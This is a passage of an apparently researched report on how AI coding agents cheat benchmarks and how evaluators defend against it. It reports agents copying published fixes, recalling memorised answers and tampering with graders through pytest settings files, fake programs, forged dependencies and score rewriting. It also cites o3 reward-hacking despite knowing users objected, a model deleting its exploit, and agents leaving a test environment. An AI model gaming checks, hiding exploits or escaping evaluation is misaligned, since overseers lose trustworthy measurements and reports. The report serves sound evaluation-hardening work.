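An agent may copy a fix it could have written because copying takes less work. The 32% is a fair count of the passes that Opus 4.8 earned in the standard run, but it badly underestimates what the model can do. The 73.0% from the strict harness is a better estimate of its ability without the published fix, though it may be slightly too low because the harness also blocked documentation and other ordinary sources of help.

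### When looking something up is research

Developers search the web constantly, so a search alone is not evidence of cheating. Adams and colleagues describe a borderline case from a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about path tracing, which renders images by simulating rays of light. The agent searched for similar problems, found a small path tracer called smallpt on its author's website, and took inspiration from the program without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill.

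They contrast it with another task from the same benchmark, in which an agent had to work out the moves in a video of the text adventure Zork. An agent running GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the commands used in that particular run. This agent was looking for the answer to the task, whereas the first agent had found a general technique.

CAISI's test is whether the information would be available in the situation that the benchmark imitates. Most readers of a SWE-bench score want to know how the agent handles new bugs, and a developer facing a new bug cannot look up a fix that no one has written yet. Developers do often find that a newer version of a library has fixed their bug, and upgrading is then sensible. Finding such fixes is a useful skill, and Jain agrees that some evaluations should leave access open to test how well agents use the resources around them.

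Most cases can be classified by asking whether the information existed when the user filed the issue and whether it solves that specific task. The merged pull request fails both tests because it came later and solves the task, while smallpt passes both. One attempt that Poolside's team lists as a hack is harder to classify. The agent tried to download what it described as a much older release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to see how a function had looked before recent changes. A developer working on the bug at the time could have done the same, so by CAISI's test this looks more like research.

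The commands an agent runs are not enough to tell whether it copied the fix either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists searches of the git log as evidence of history mining, but developers run the same searches to learn why a line of code exists. A reviewer has to check what the search found and whether the agent used it. In a transcript from *Coding or Cheating?*, an agent recalled that the video software FFmpeg had received a fix for the bug it was working on, and looked for later commits that might contain it. The agent had tried to copy the fix, but it found no such commits and designed its patch from the code instead.

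Evaluators can also tell the agent what it may not use. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-Bench Pro prompts that forbade "online solutions or hints specific to this task" and copying from elsewhere in the git project. In early tests on a version of its model that was especially prone to copying, the added sentence reduced copying but did not stop it. The instruction is still useful because it rules out an unclear task as an excuse for copying.

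### Answers memorised in training

The FFmpeg agent had information about a fix before it looked anything up. Models are trained on large amounts of open-source code, which may include the solution to a benchmark task. The transcript shows the steps an agent takes to retrieve a fix, but may show no sign that a model reproduced one from its training data. Using tasks written after the model's training rules out memorisation, but the agent can still retrieve the answer if someone has published it before the run.

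OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and varied its prompts to draw out details. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the line numbers of the change and the new pattern for validating usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

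The example from GPT-5.2 is less conclusive. The prompt said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess most of the fix from that. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model had memorised. On SWE-Bench Pro it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common memorisation is. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts checked its responses for correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes cases where a model merely named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do from the issue. On more than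 18% of tasks, models recalled parts of the patch or tests, which is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

To test whether familiarity raises scores, the same researchers disguised the repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the section near the bug to look different but behave the same. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which they ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue had almost none.

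In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised version, but it submitted the same patch both times. Across the two models analysed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing where to look, which a developer who has worked on Django for years also knows.

The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory, since an invented name such as LedgerSuite is less informative than Django's own QuerySet. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the model had solved just 19 of those tasks before the disguise, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five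 tasks.

Comparing an agent's code with the original gives mixed results. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measured the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also appeared in the public project. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never reached half on any task. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests refactoring and test writing, found that passing solutions looked little like the reference patches. The paper cautions that this does not rule out memorisation. It also used rewritten task descriptions, which may have made the originals harder to recall.

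Some developers now try to correct their published scores for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged tasks from Opus 4.7's headline scores. Cursor made no such correction with its strict harness, and Opus 4.8 is one of the three models with the strongest signs of memorisation in *E2E-SWE*, so its 73.0% may still include memorised fixes.

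## Blocking access to the answers

An evaluator can stop an agent from looking up an answer during the run, but can't remove one that the model has memorised. The five steps, in order, are cleaning the repository's history, deleting other copies of the answer from the image, limiting network access in each phase of the run, switching off web tools that operate outside the sandbox, and testing the result with real agents.

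Blocking access to the answers can lower scores substantially. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks (68%). This result is close to the estimate from Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8.

### Cleaning the container

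The simplest way to clean the git history is to replace it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moves the original git folder to a hidden path, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original when the tests run. The agent can still use git to track its own changes, and the repository it sees contains no later commits. But the original folder is still in the container, where an agent could find it by searching the whole disk, and CAIS has published the path. Keeping the folder outside the container until the agent has stopped would be safer.

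A single commit also hides the earlier history, which a developer could consult. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes how Superconductor keeps the history up to the task's starting point and removes the rest. Its cleanup deletes all links to remote copies and every other branch and tag, empties the reflog (git's record of where its branches used to point), and then erases every commit that nothing refers to. The last two steps matter because git keeps a deleted branch's commits for a while, and an agent that knows a commit's identifier can still open it.

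Other copies of the answer can be harder to find. CAISI found that agents had read the solution to a task in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, from a configuration file left within their reach. An evaluator can search the finished image, including caches and installed packages, for distinctive lines from the reference solution and the hidden tests. The evaluator can also check that no installed program is a newer version of the project under test, like the copy of jq in Cursor's audit.

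All this helps only if the harness uses the cleaned image. CAIS fixed its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro, but warns that the official images in Harbor, the framework it uses to run benchmarks, may still have the leaks.

### Network rules for each phase

V2's "locked protocol" leaves the network open during setup. While the agent works, the sandbox can reach only the model endpoint, the address the scaffold uses to communicate with the model. The network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies during their tests.

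Reopening the network for grading leaves a small gap, because the agent's code runs then and a patch could in principle download the fix as the tests start. A reviewer could see the download code in the patch, but installing the dependencies in advance would remove the opportunity. Epoch AI keeps the network off, but some tests need a connection, which is one reason it leaves out 16 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

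Sandbox rules don't cover tools that run outside the sandbox. Some scaffolds offer a web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. The search request and its results both pass through the model endpoint, which the sandbox has to allow. Dan and colleagues therefore disabled the web tools in Anthropic's Claude Code and the hosted search in OpenAI's Codex.

### Three policies for the agent's network

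While the agent is working, an evaluator can block known sources of answers, allow only package registries, or allow only the model endpoint.

| Policy | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sites | Visits to the listed code hosts and benchmark sites | Mirrors, archives, package registries and any other unlisted site | Installing dependencies that come from a listed site |
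| Allowlist of package registries | Pull requests, web searches and most other sites | Newer releases of the project under test | Reading online documentation; downloads from other sites |
| Model endpoint only | All direct downloads by the agent | Answers in the image or the model's memory; web tools run by the provider | Installing any package that setup left out; reading online documentation |

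CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses through the container's hosts file, which tells the container where to find named sites. Agents can still reach the registries, web archives and other code hosts that Poolside's agents tried after losing access to GitHub. An agent with administrator rights could also edit the file, so enforcing the block outside the container is better. CAIS cautions that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes.

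Even an incomplete blocklist can change a score considerably. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, blocks a list of code hosts. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were blocked, while 15 failures became passes. If chance caused about 15 changes in each direction, roughly 170 of the lost passes had depended on the leaks.

Blocking a code host is difficult when agents also need it to install dependencies. A Go package's name is usually the address of its repository, which is often on GitHub, so the installer may need the same site that holds the fix. Agents can avoid GitHub by using Go's public proxy, which stores copies of packages, but the proxy also supplies newer versions of the project that the agent is supposed to repair.

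Python has the same problem. In CAISI's runs, o3 sometimes used pip, Python's package installer, to fetch newer library versions, and an allowlist of package registries would have permitted those downloads. A private registry holding only versions released before the fix would prevent them, but the evaluator would need different rules for different tasks. The testing tool pytest, for example, is one of the projects in SWE-bench and also a dependency of many others.

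V2 avoids these complications by allowing connections only to the model endpoint. To see what this prevented, Dan and colleagues examined runs of Claude Opus 5 with the network open. The agent contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The lock stopped all of these requests. In one locked run, Gemini disguised a request to Go's package proxy as traffic to the model endpoint, and the filter blocked that too.

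Five per cent is far below the 57% of transcripts in which Cursor found Opus 4.8 looking up the fix online, but the model and the setup were different. The lookups also had little effect on Opus 5's score, because it solved all but four tasks with the network locked.

Blocking internet access also prevents some ordinary work. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents in CAISI's evaluations used the internet mostly to install packages. On V2, some agents that could not download a dependency forged one, but the forgeries failed when the harness graded the patch in a clean container. Evaluators can reduce the problem by installing everything a task needs during setup and telling the agent what is available. The V2 team added such details to five instructions, including the lack of a network and the exact version of a dependency.

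CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and a list of approved sites, because agents also had good reasons to consult documentation and a public database of factored numbers. For tasks built from public fixes, the best default is to allow only the model endpoint. The other two policies leave open routes that agents have already used to reach answers, and most legitimate work that needs the network can be done during setup.

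### Search blocklists in web-enabled evaluations

Some evaluations test how well a model searches the web, so the evaluator can't cut off web access. AI companies filter the web instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this filtering for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across dozens of subjects. The company applied one blocklist to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages.

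The published list has more than 70 entries. It covers Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, seven addresses of the same web archive, two code search engines, and services such as Google Translate's proxy that can display a blocked page under another address. Many entries are single pages, including two posts on X, which suggests that Anthropic added them as it discovered leaks. A list built this way will usually miss leaks that Anthropic has not yet discovered.

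Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens pages. In internal tests, a model that could request any address had used public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox, where it could make any request. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. Another model then checks every transcript for answers that got through.

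Blocking sites works only when the evaluator knows which ones to block. *Search time Contamination* reports that scores fell 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, counting only the contaminated questions. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face may not have been the only source of leaks.

An alternative is to filter by content. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on a web research benchmark, reports that the most effective measure was to block search results containing any variation of the name "BrowseComp". After Anthropic reran the flagged problems with a blocklist, the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The summary also reports leaks through some shopping sites, which turn search queries into permanent web addresses, so later agents could find traces of earlier agents' work.

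Neither kind of filter works well for coding benchmarks. A filter on the name "SWE-Bench Pro" would hide copies of the benchmark but not the original pull request, which predates the benchmark. Blocking all of GitHub would hide the pull request, but also much documentation that a developer would reasonably read.

### Closing a route and closing the channel

After evaluators repair a leak, they need to check whether the repair worked. Luo and colleagues distinguish two results. "Route closure" means that repeating the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. "Empirical channel closure" means that, in a given set of new attempts with given agents and harnesses, none reaches the information by any route. This result covers only the attempts evaluators made, so another agent might still get through.

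Three repairs illustrate the difference. One involved a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had opened the fix through git. The repair reduced the number of branches, tags and other references in the image from 692 to one. Repeating the agent's command then produced an error, and fresh agents solved the task honestly.

The Ansible repair could easily have gone wrong. The task's configuration also listed the fix's identifier in a field that the harness never executes. Deleting that field would have removed the identifier from the file without closing the leak. The automated version of the repair also had to remove a setting that pointed to the old prebuilt image, so that the harness would build the clean one.

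Another repair was to a task from Agents' Last Exam, a different agent benchmark, in which the agent has to describe the links and joints of an industrial robot from its 3D files. Three models had found a published description of the robot, each in a different repository. Blocking only those three addresses would have left any other copy available, so the researchers cut off external network access altogether. They then gave each model three fresh attempts. Only one of the nine passed, a run in which Claude Fable 5 worked out the position of every joint from the shapes of the parts. The task was still solvable, but it was much harder than the original passes had suggested.

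The remaining repair shows most clearly that blocking one route to the answers can leave another open. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had opened the protected commit through git. An early version of the repair blocked that command, and replaying the exploit confirmed that it no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven attempts in a live rerun read it. After the researchers removed the copy, fresh attempts by two models produced one legitimate pass, and none reached the protected material.

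These three tasks, from two benchmarks, are too few to estimate how often a repair leaves a second route open, but they show that replaying the old exploit isn't enough to find a second route.

### Testing a repair

The procedure that Luo and colleagues used makes a practical acceptance test for any repair:

1. Rebuild the task as the harness will run it and replay the recorded exploit. It should retrieve nothing useful.
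2. Run fresh agents on the repaired task and review their transcripts by the same standard that identified the original exploit. None should reach the answer by another route.
3. Confirm that the reference solution still earns full credit and that at least one fresh agent passes honestly.

If no agent honestly passes a repaired task, Luo and colleagues call it sealed but not yet validated for reuse. The task may be hard, or the repair may have removed something that an honest solution needs.

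A few fresh attempts can miss a remaining leak. If one attempt in seven finds a second route, as happened with the hidden test, four attempts have a 54% chance of all missing it. An evaluator would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. Running that many on hundreds of tasks takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to inspect every image automatically and save repeated runs for tasks with a known leak.

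An agent that is trying to cheat should find leaks faster than one that is trying to solve the task. According to Luo and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo team uses a dedicated "hack agent" to probe its training environments. The agent checks known routes to the answers and searches for new ones, and the team tightens the restrictions after each round.

A fix that works against today's agents may fail against the next model. Of the 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 exploited 25 that the earlier Opus 4.7 had not, while Opus 4.7 exploited only one that Fable 5 had not. Differences in configuration may explain part of this, but evaluators should still repeat the test with each new model generation.

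### Keeping the work realistic

The main objection to a sealed sandbox is that developers don't work in one. They install packages, read documentation and search for error messages, and an agent that does these things well is more useful than one that doesn't. A score from a sealed run is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses outside help. CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do.

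The network can stay mostly open if the answer isn't on it, and one way to keep it off is to build tasks from a private repository. The fix should then exist only on the company's own machines and its code host, which makes a short blocklist much more effective.

Even a benchmark built on private code can expose its answers by default. Superconductor built one from ten of its own merged pull requests, and agents retrieved the solution in 49 of 339 attempts. They reused the code directly in 32 of those attempts, and studied the solution and relied on it in the other 17. Superconductor then cleaned the Git history and blocked GitHub, but left the rest of the network as it was. Rajendhran reports that when the agents ran again, their logs contained no reference to the merged fix or to any later commit. Only two agents tried to fetch the missing history.

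The ranking also changed. Grok 4.5, running in Cursor at its highest effort setting, fell from first to eighth. Superconductor sells benchmarks of this kind, and ten tasks from one codebase are too few to rank agents in general. A private benchmark may still be more relevant than a public one to a company choosing an agent for its own code, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the score.

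Another way is to write new tasks that no one has solved in public. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE are of this kind, and Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on them. But new tasks need new tests, which can be unfair. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures, it found that tests written around a single reference solution had rejected some valid implementations, including ones that checked their inputs more carefully than the task required. Anthropic has an interest in explaining away its model's failures, but the fault it describes is common in other benchmarks.

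New tasks also lose this advantage once someone posts a solution. Anthropic could not rule out contamination even on mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, because the model's training data may have included papers from that month.

An evaluator who needs to measure both what an agent can work out on its own and how it uses outside sources can run the same tasks twice, once without network access and once with it. Evaluators should report the network policy with each score. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading the transcripts those evaluators had posted.

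## Keeping submitted code away from the grader

An agent that can't solve a task can still pass by interfering with the grading. To test the agent's code, the verifier has to run it, and many harnesses do this in the container where the agent has just been working. By then the agent may have changed the test settings, the installed libraries or the programs that run the tests. The harness reads the results from a log or file in the same container, so there is no independent evidence that the tests ran.

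### How a submission can change its own grade

Submitted code can change its own test results by altering the test configuration. The testing tool pytest automatically loads a settings file from the project's folder. Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley showed that nine lines in this file can change every reported result to a pass. SWE-bench's harness restores the test files that the developers changed but keeps other files the agent added. A submission that contains only this settings file therefore passes almost every task.

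An agent can also replace system programs, as with the fake Python program that prints PASSED. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that calls for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The researchers had told agents to look for shortcuts. One was to replace the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected values. Another was to install empty packages with the right names.

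A forged dependency is a fake or altered copy of a library that the project needs. It can make the tests pass in the agent's container even though the same code would fail on anyone else's machine.

Finally, the submitted code may be able to read the expected answers while the tests run. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code. While attacking early versions of the benchmark's verifiers, Zeng, Liu and Lin wrote a program that looked up the expected outputs on disk. It passed 62 of 133 test cases in a task about the Go programming language.

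### The Berkeley audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking in benchmarks for coding, web browsing and other agent tasks, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment | SWE-bench Verified loads test settings that the agent wrote |
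| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench runs some database answers as Python |
| Prompt injection | A language-model judge treats the agent's answer as instructions | A WebArena answer can include an order to mark it correct |
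| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts an answer that merely contains the right words | On many WebArena tasks, a list of every number from 0 to 999 counts as correct |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code doesn't check what it should | MLE-bench does not count a crash in the grader as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
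| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench's database container has administrator rights and can control other containers |

The team then built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search the code for these flaws, and then write and test an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only the information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

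BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on the whole database section but on too few other tasks to reach 90%. Most of the flaws affected either one task or an entire benchmark, so the number of flaws matters less than whether any one of them affects every task.

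These scores are lower limits, since a better exploit may exist. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an exploit in the team's first audit scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In the later audit, BenchJack's exploit scored at least 90%.

Wang and colleagues next had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. The researchers blame designs in which the agent and the verifier share an environment, a problem that small code changes can't fix. Wang told Buntz that traditional software development included a system design stage that many agent benchmarks skip.

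AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro responded best. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of hackable tasks was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their success, so zero means only that it found no further exploit.

### What agents do without instructions to cheat

The Berkeley team designed BenchJack to cheat, so its results show what an agent could do, not how often ordinary agents try. But evaluators have caught several models cheating in ordinary runs.

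The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In 2025, as Zhong and colleagues note, METR found that OpenAI's o3 had reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Its methods included searching the running program for the grader's data and replacing parts of the grader. On some tasks where the model could see the scoring code, the rate reached 100%. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the AI systems were aware that users did not want this behaviour and cheated anyway.

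A software engineer repeated part of this work in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, using a task known for frequent cheating. The agent has to make a training script run faster while producing almost the same model, and it can cheat by copying the finished model instead of training one. A language-model judge found cheating in all ten of o3's runs. Telling o3 not to copy the model made no difference, nor did rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. This is a small test on one task, but it suggests that a warning can reduce cheating without eliminating it.

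Later models have also cheated. METR reports many cases in its evaluation of GPT-5. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which the model deleted its exploit after using it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left the test environment, and METR concluded the next month that they had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Dan and colleagues found that models forged dependencies on SWE-Bench Pro V2. In three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no network access, either invented entries in the files Go uses to check its dependencies or edited the stored copies of the libraries. Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling each forged a version of a library. All these submissions passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a clean container.

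The forgeries were rare, and three extra passes would have raised Gemini's score by only about half a percentage point. Luo and colleagues also found on Terminal-Bench that some models seem to cheat much less than others. BenchJack's near-perfect scores are therefore not an estimate of how much published scores are inflated. But an evaluator who compares models needs a verifier that is secure against all of them, because cheating by even one can change the ranking.

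### Grading in a fresh container

The most useful defence is to grade the agent's work in a container the agent has never used. V2's harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image and runs the verifier there. A fake Python program or an edited library cache stays in the old container because neither is part of the patch.

Grading in a fresh container can also keep honest agents from failing because of changes they made to their own containers. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues graded runs in the agents' own containers. In 13 runs, the agent had rebuilt part of a project with a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, and the grader crashed, so those runs counted as failures. Grading only the patch in a fresh container would probably have avoided the conflict.

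The patch can still contain changes to the tests, so before V2's verifier adds the hidden tests, it restores every file that those tests will change, along with any test data that the agent modified. It also removes the agent's own tests if they conflict with the hidden ones. V2 makes exceptions for six tasks whose reference solutions legitimately alter test data.

The verifier also deletes Python's compiled files, which can be out of date. In one case, an agent set its changes aside with git and then restored them. The compiled files still matched the old code, so the verifier tested the project without the agent's fix.

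In some benchmarks the agent builds a whole program, so there is no small patch to grade. Zeng, Liu and Lin copy the agent's workspace to a separate container and rebuild the program from source, ignoring any program the agent already built. The submitted code runs without special privileges and can't read the expected outputs or write to the score file. The verifier stops all the agent's processes before it calculates the result.

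Each of these rules blocks an attack that can otherwise succeed. In one early version of the benchmark, a submission started a background process that replaced the recorded score with full marks. Submitted code may also stop the tests early to avoid failing them, so the harness gives zero if the build fails, the tests exceed their time limit or fewer tests run than expected.

After any change to the verifier, the evaluator should again confirm that an empty patch fails and the reference solution passes on every task. These checks don't test whether submitted code can tamper with the verifier, so the evaluator should also submit some known exploits and confirm that they fail.

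Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 questions for this kind of review. They advise asking "what if the agent controlled this?" about every input the scorer reads.

### What a clean re-grade misses

A fresh container removes only what the agent left outside its submission. If the agent's patch includes an imitation of a missing library, the harness copies that imitation into the fresh container. Dan and colleagues therefore check patches for settings that redirect a dependency to the agent's own files, for checksums of libraries that the image doesn't contain, and for large new folders that resemble outside software.

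The nine-line pytest file is also part of the patch, so it still takes effect when the patch is moved to a clean container. The verifier must therefore remove or replace new test settings as well as restore the original tests. This is harder when a project has a legitimate reason to change its settings.

Even with the right files in place, the submitted code usually runs in the same process as the tests, so it can alter the testing tools as it loads. Testing a program from outside, through its command line or network interface, gives the code less opportunity to do this. Zeng, Liu and Lin use this approach, but the tests for many SWE-bench tasks check individual functions, so they have to load the agent's code directly.

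A clean re-grade also accepts a copied fix or code that exploits a weak test, since neither depends on tampering.

### Using one agent to attack and another to repair

Checking every verifier by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Zhong and colleagues first tested how many of 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks could be exploited. They asked three frontier models, which could not see the verifier's code, to pass each task without solving it. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16%. They used a language model to identify which passes were exploits and found no false positives in the first 49 hackable tasks they checked.

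*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with many of the same authors, gives a higher figure of 22%, with exploits on 409 of 1,860 tasks. Both papers count 3,632 successful exploit attempts, so the difference probably comes from how they handled tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the figure is 15% in the earlier paper and 53% in the later one. Both are well below BenchJack's near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, at least partly because BenchJack could read the verifier.

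To repair the tasks, Zhong and colleagues use three agents in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task. It can read the verifier's code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might discover later.
2. A fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.

The cycle then starts again with the repaired verifier. Fixers can share their changes, so one repair can protect every task that uses the same grading code.

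The researchers ran the loop with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, the stronger model's success rate fell to zero, from 62% with publicly known exploits and from 76% without hints. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell less, from 50% to 39% with known exploits and from 39% to 17% without hints.

Blocking exploits can also block honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, instead of using a solver, the researchers checked that the reference solution still passed. The repaired verifier rejected every honest attempt because it blocked a standard way of loading custom GPU code, which the reference solution did not use. Checking the reference solution is therefore not enough to show that a stricter verifier is fair. A further repair restored the honest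 pass rate to 98% for Gemini without letting the exploits back in.

Zeng and colleagues improved the method by moving the verifier to a separate sandbox before the loop begins. They run the reference solution to see which files it changes, and at first copy only files from those locations to the new sandbox. The fixer can later narrow the list. The solver is back, and every change must also accept a collection of earlier honest solutions. Their results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks show what each stage contributes:

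| Attempts that pass | Original | Separate verifier | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploits based on public reports | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Exploits by an agent that can read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the verifier provided most of the protection against known exploits and did not reduce the honest pass rate. When the loop ran without this step, 82.0% of the known exploits still worked. An evaluator with limited time should therefore separate the verifier first.

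A task based on Astropy shows why the loop is still useful. Grading had moved to a fresh sandbox, but the harness copied the agent's whole project folder into it, including tests the agent had changed. The fixer limited the transfer to one source file. The hacker used that file to disable the function that compares expected and actual results. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the run early. In the final test, none of Opus 5's three attacks worked, while all three succeeded against a version the fixer had repaired only once.

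The main reason for caution is in the third row of the table, where an agent that could read the repaired verifier still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. On KernelBench, the equivalent figure was 81.1%. Keeping the verifier's code out of the sandbox helps, but many benchmarks publish that code, and a model may have seen it in training.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe one that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the container, the result looks like an ordinary deletion. The evaluator has to give the verifier access to the underlying storage or drop the task.

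## Code that passes the tests without doing the job

Code can pass tests that run exactly as intended and still not meet the specification, and protecting the verifier doesn't prevent this. An agent that can see the tests can write code that fits them and does little else. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch that special-cased `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact path that the test checked. The test passed, but the bug remained for other paths.

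Code can also pass tests by returning stored outputs for known inputs. Its features can each pass their own test but fail when a user combines them. If the agent can write to the test files, it may edit or delete a test that its code fails.

Hidden tests make it difficult for an agent to fit its code to the tests without doing the job. This is easier in benchmarks that show the agent some of the tests, in some training environments, and in users' own projects.

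### SpecBench compares visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure the problem with two sets of tests for the same program. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Each task has three stages:

1. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. For a SQL database, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results.
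2. The agent writes code, runs the visible tests and revises its work over many steps. A search program around the agent decides which version to develop further.
3. The researchers run held-out tests on the result. These combine the same features, for example in a single query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. The specification already requires such combinations.

If *v* is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *h* is the share of held-out tests, then

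*gap* = *v* − *h*

One agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate handler for each kind of command, and the handlers shared no information. So when a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the results by a joined column, the grouping code could not find that column.

The largest gaps came from deliberate exploits. On the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program and returned the stored answer. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search program selected the table because it passed more visible tests.

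| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler that memorised the test programs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |

A bad program can have a small gap, since one that passes no tests has a gap of zero. Evaluators should therefore report the held-out score alongside the gap.

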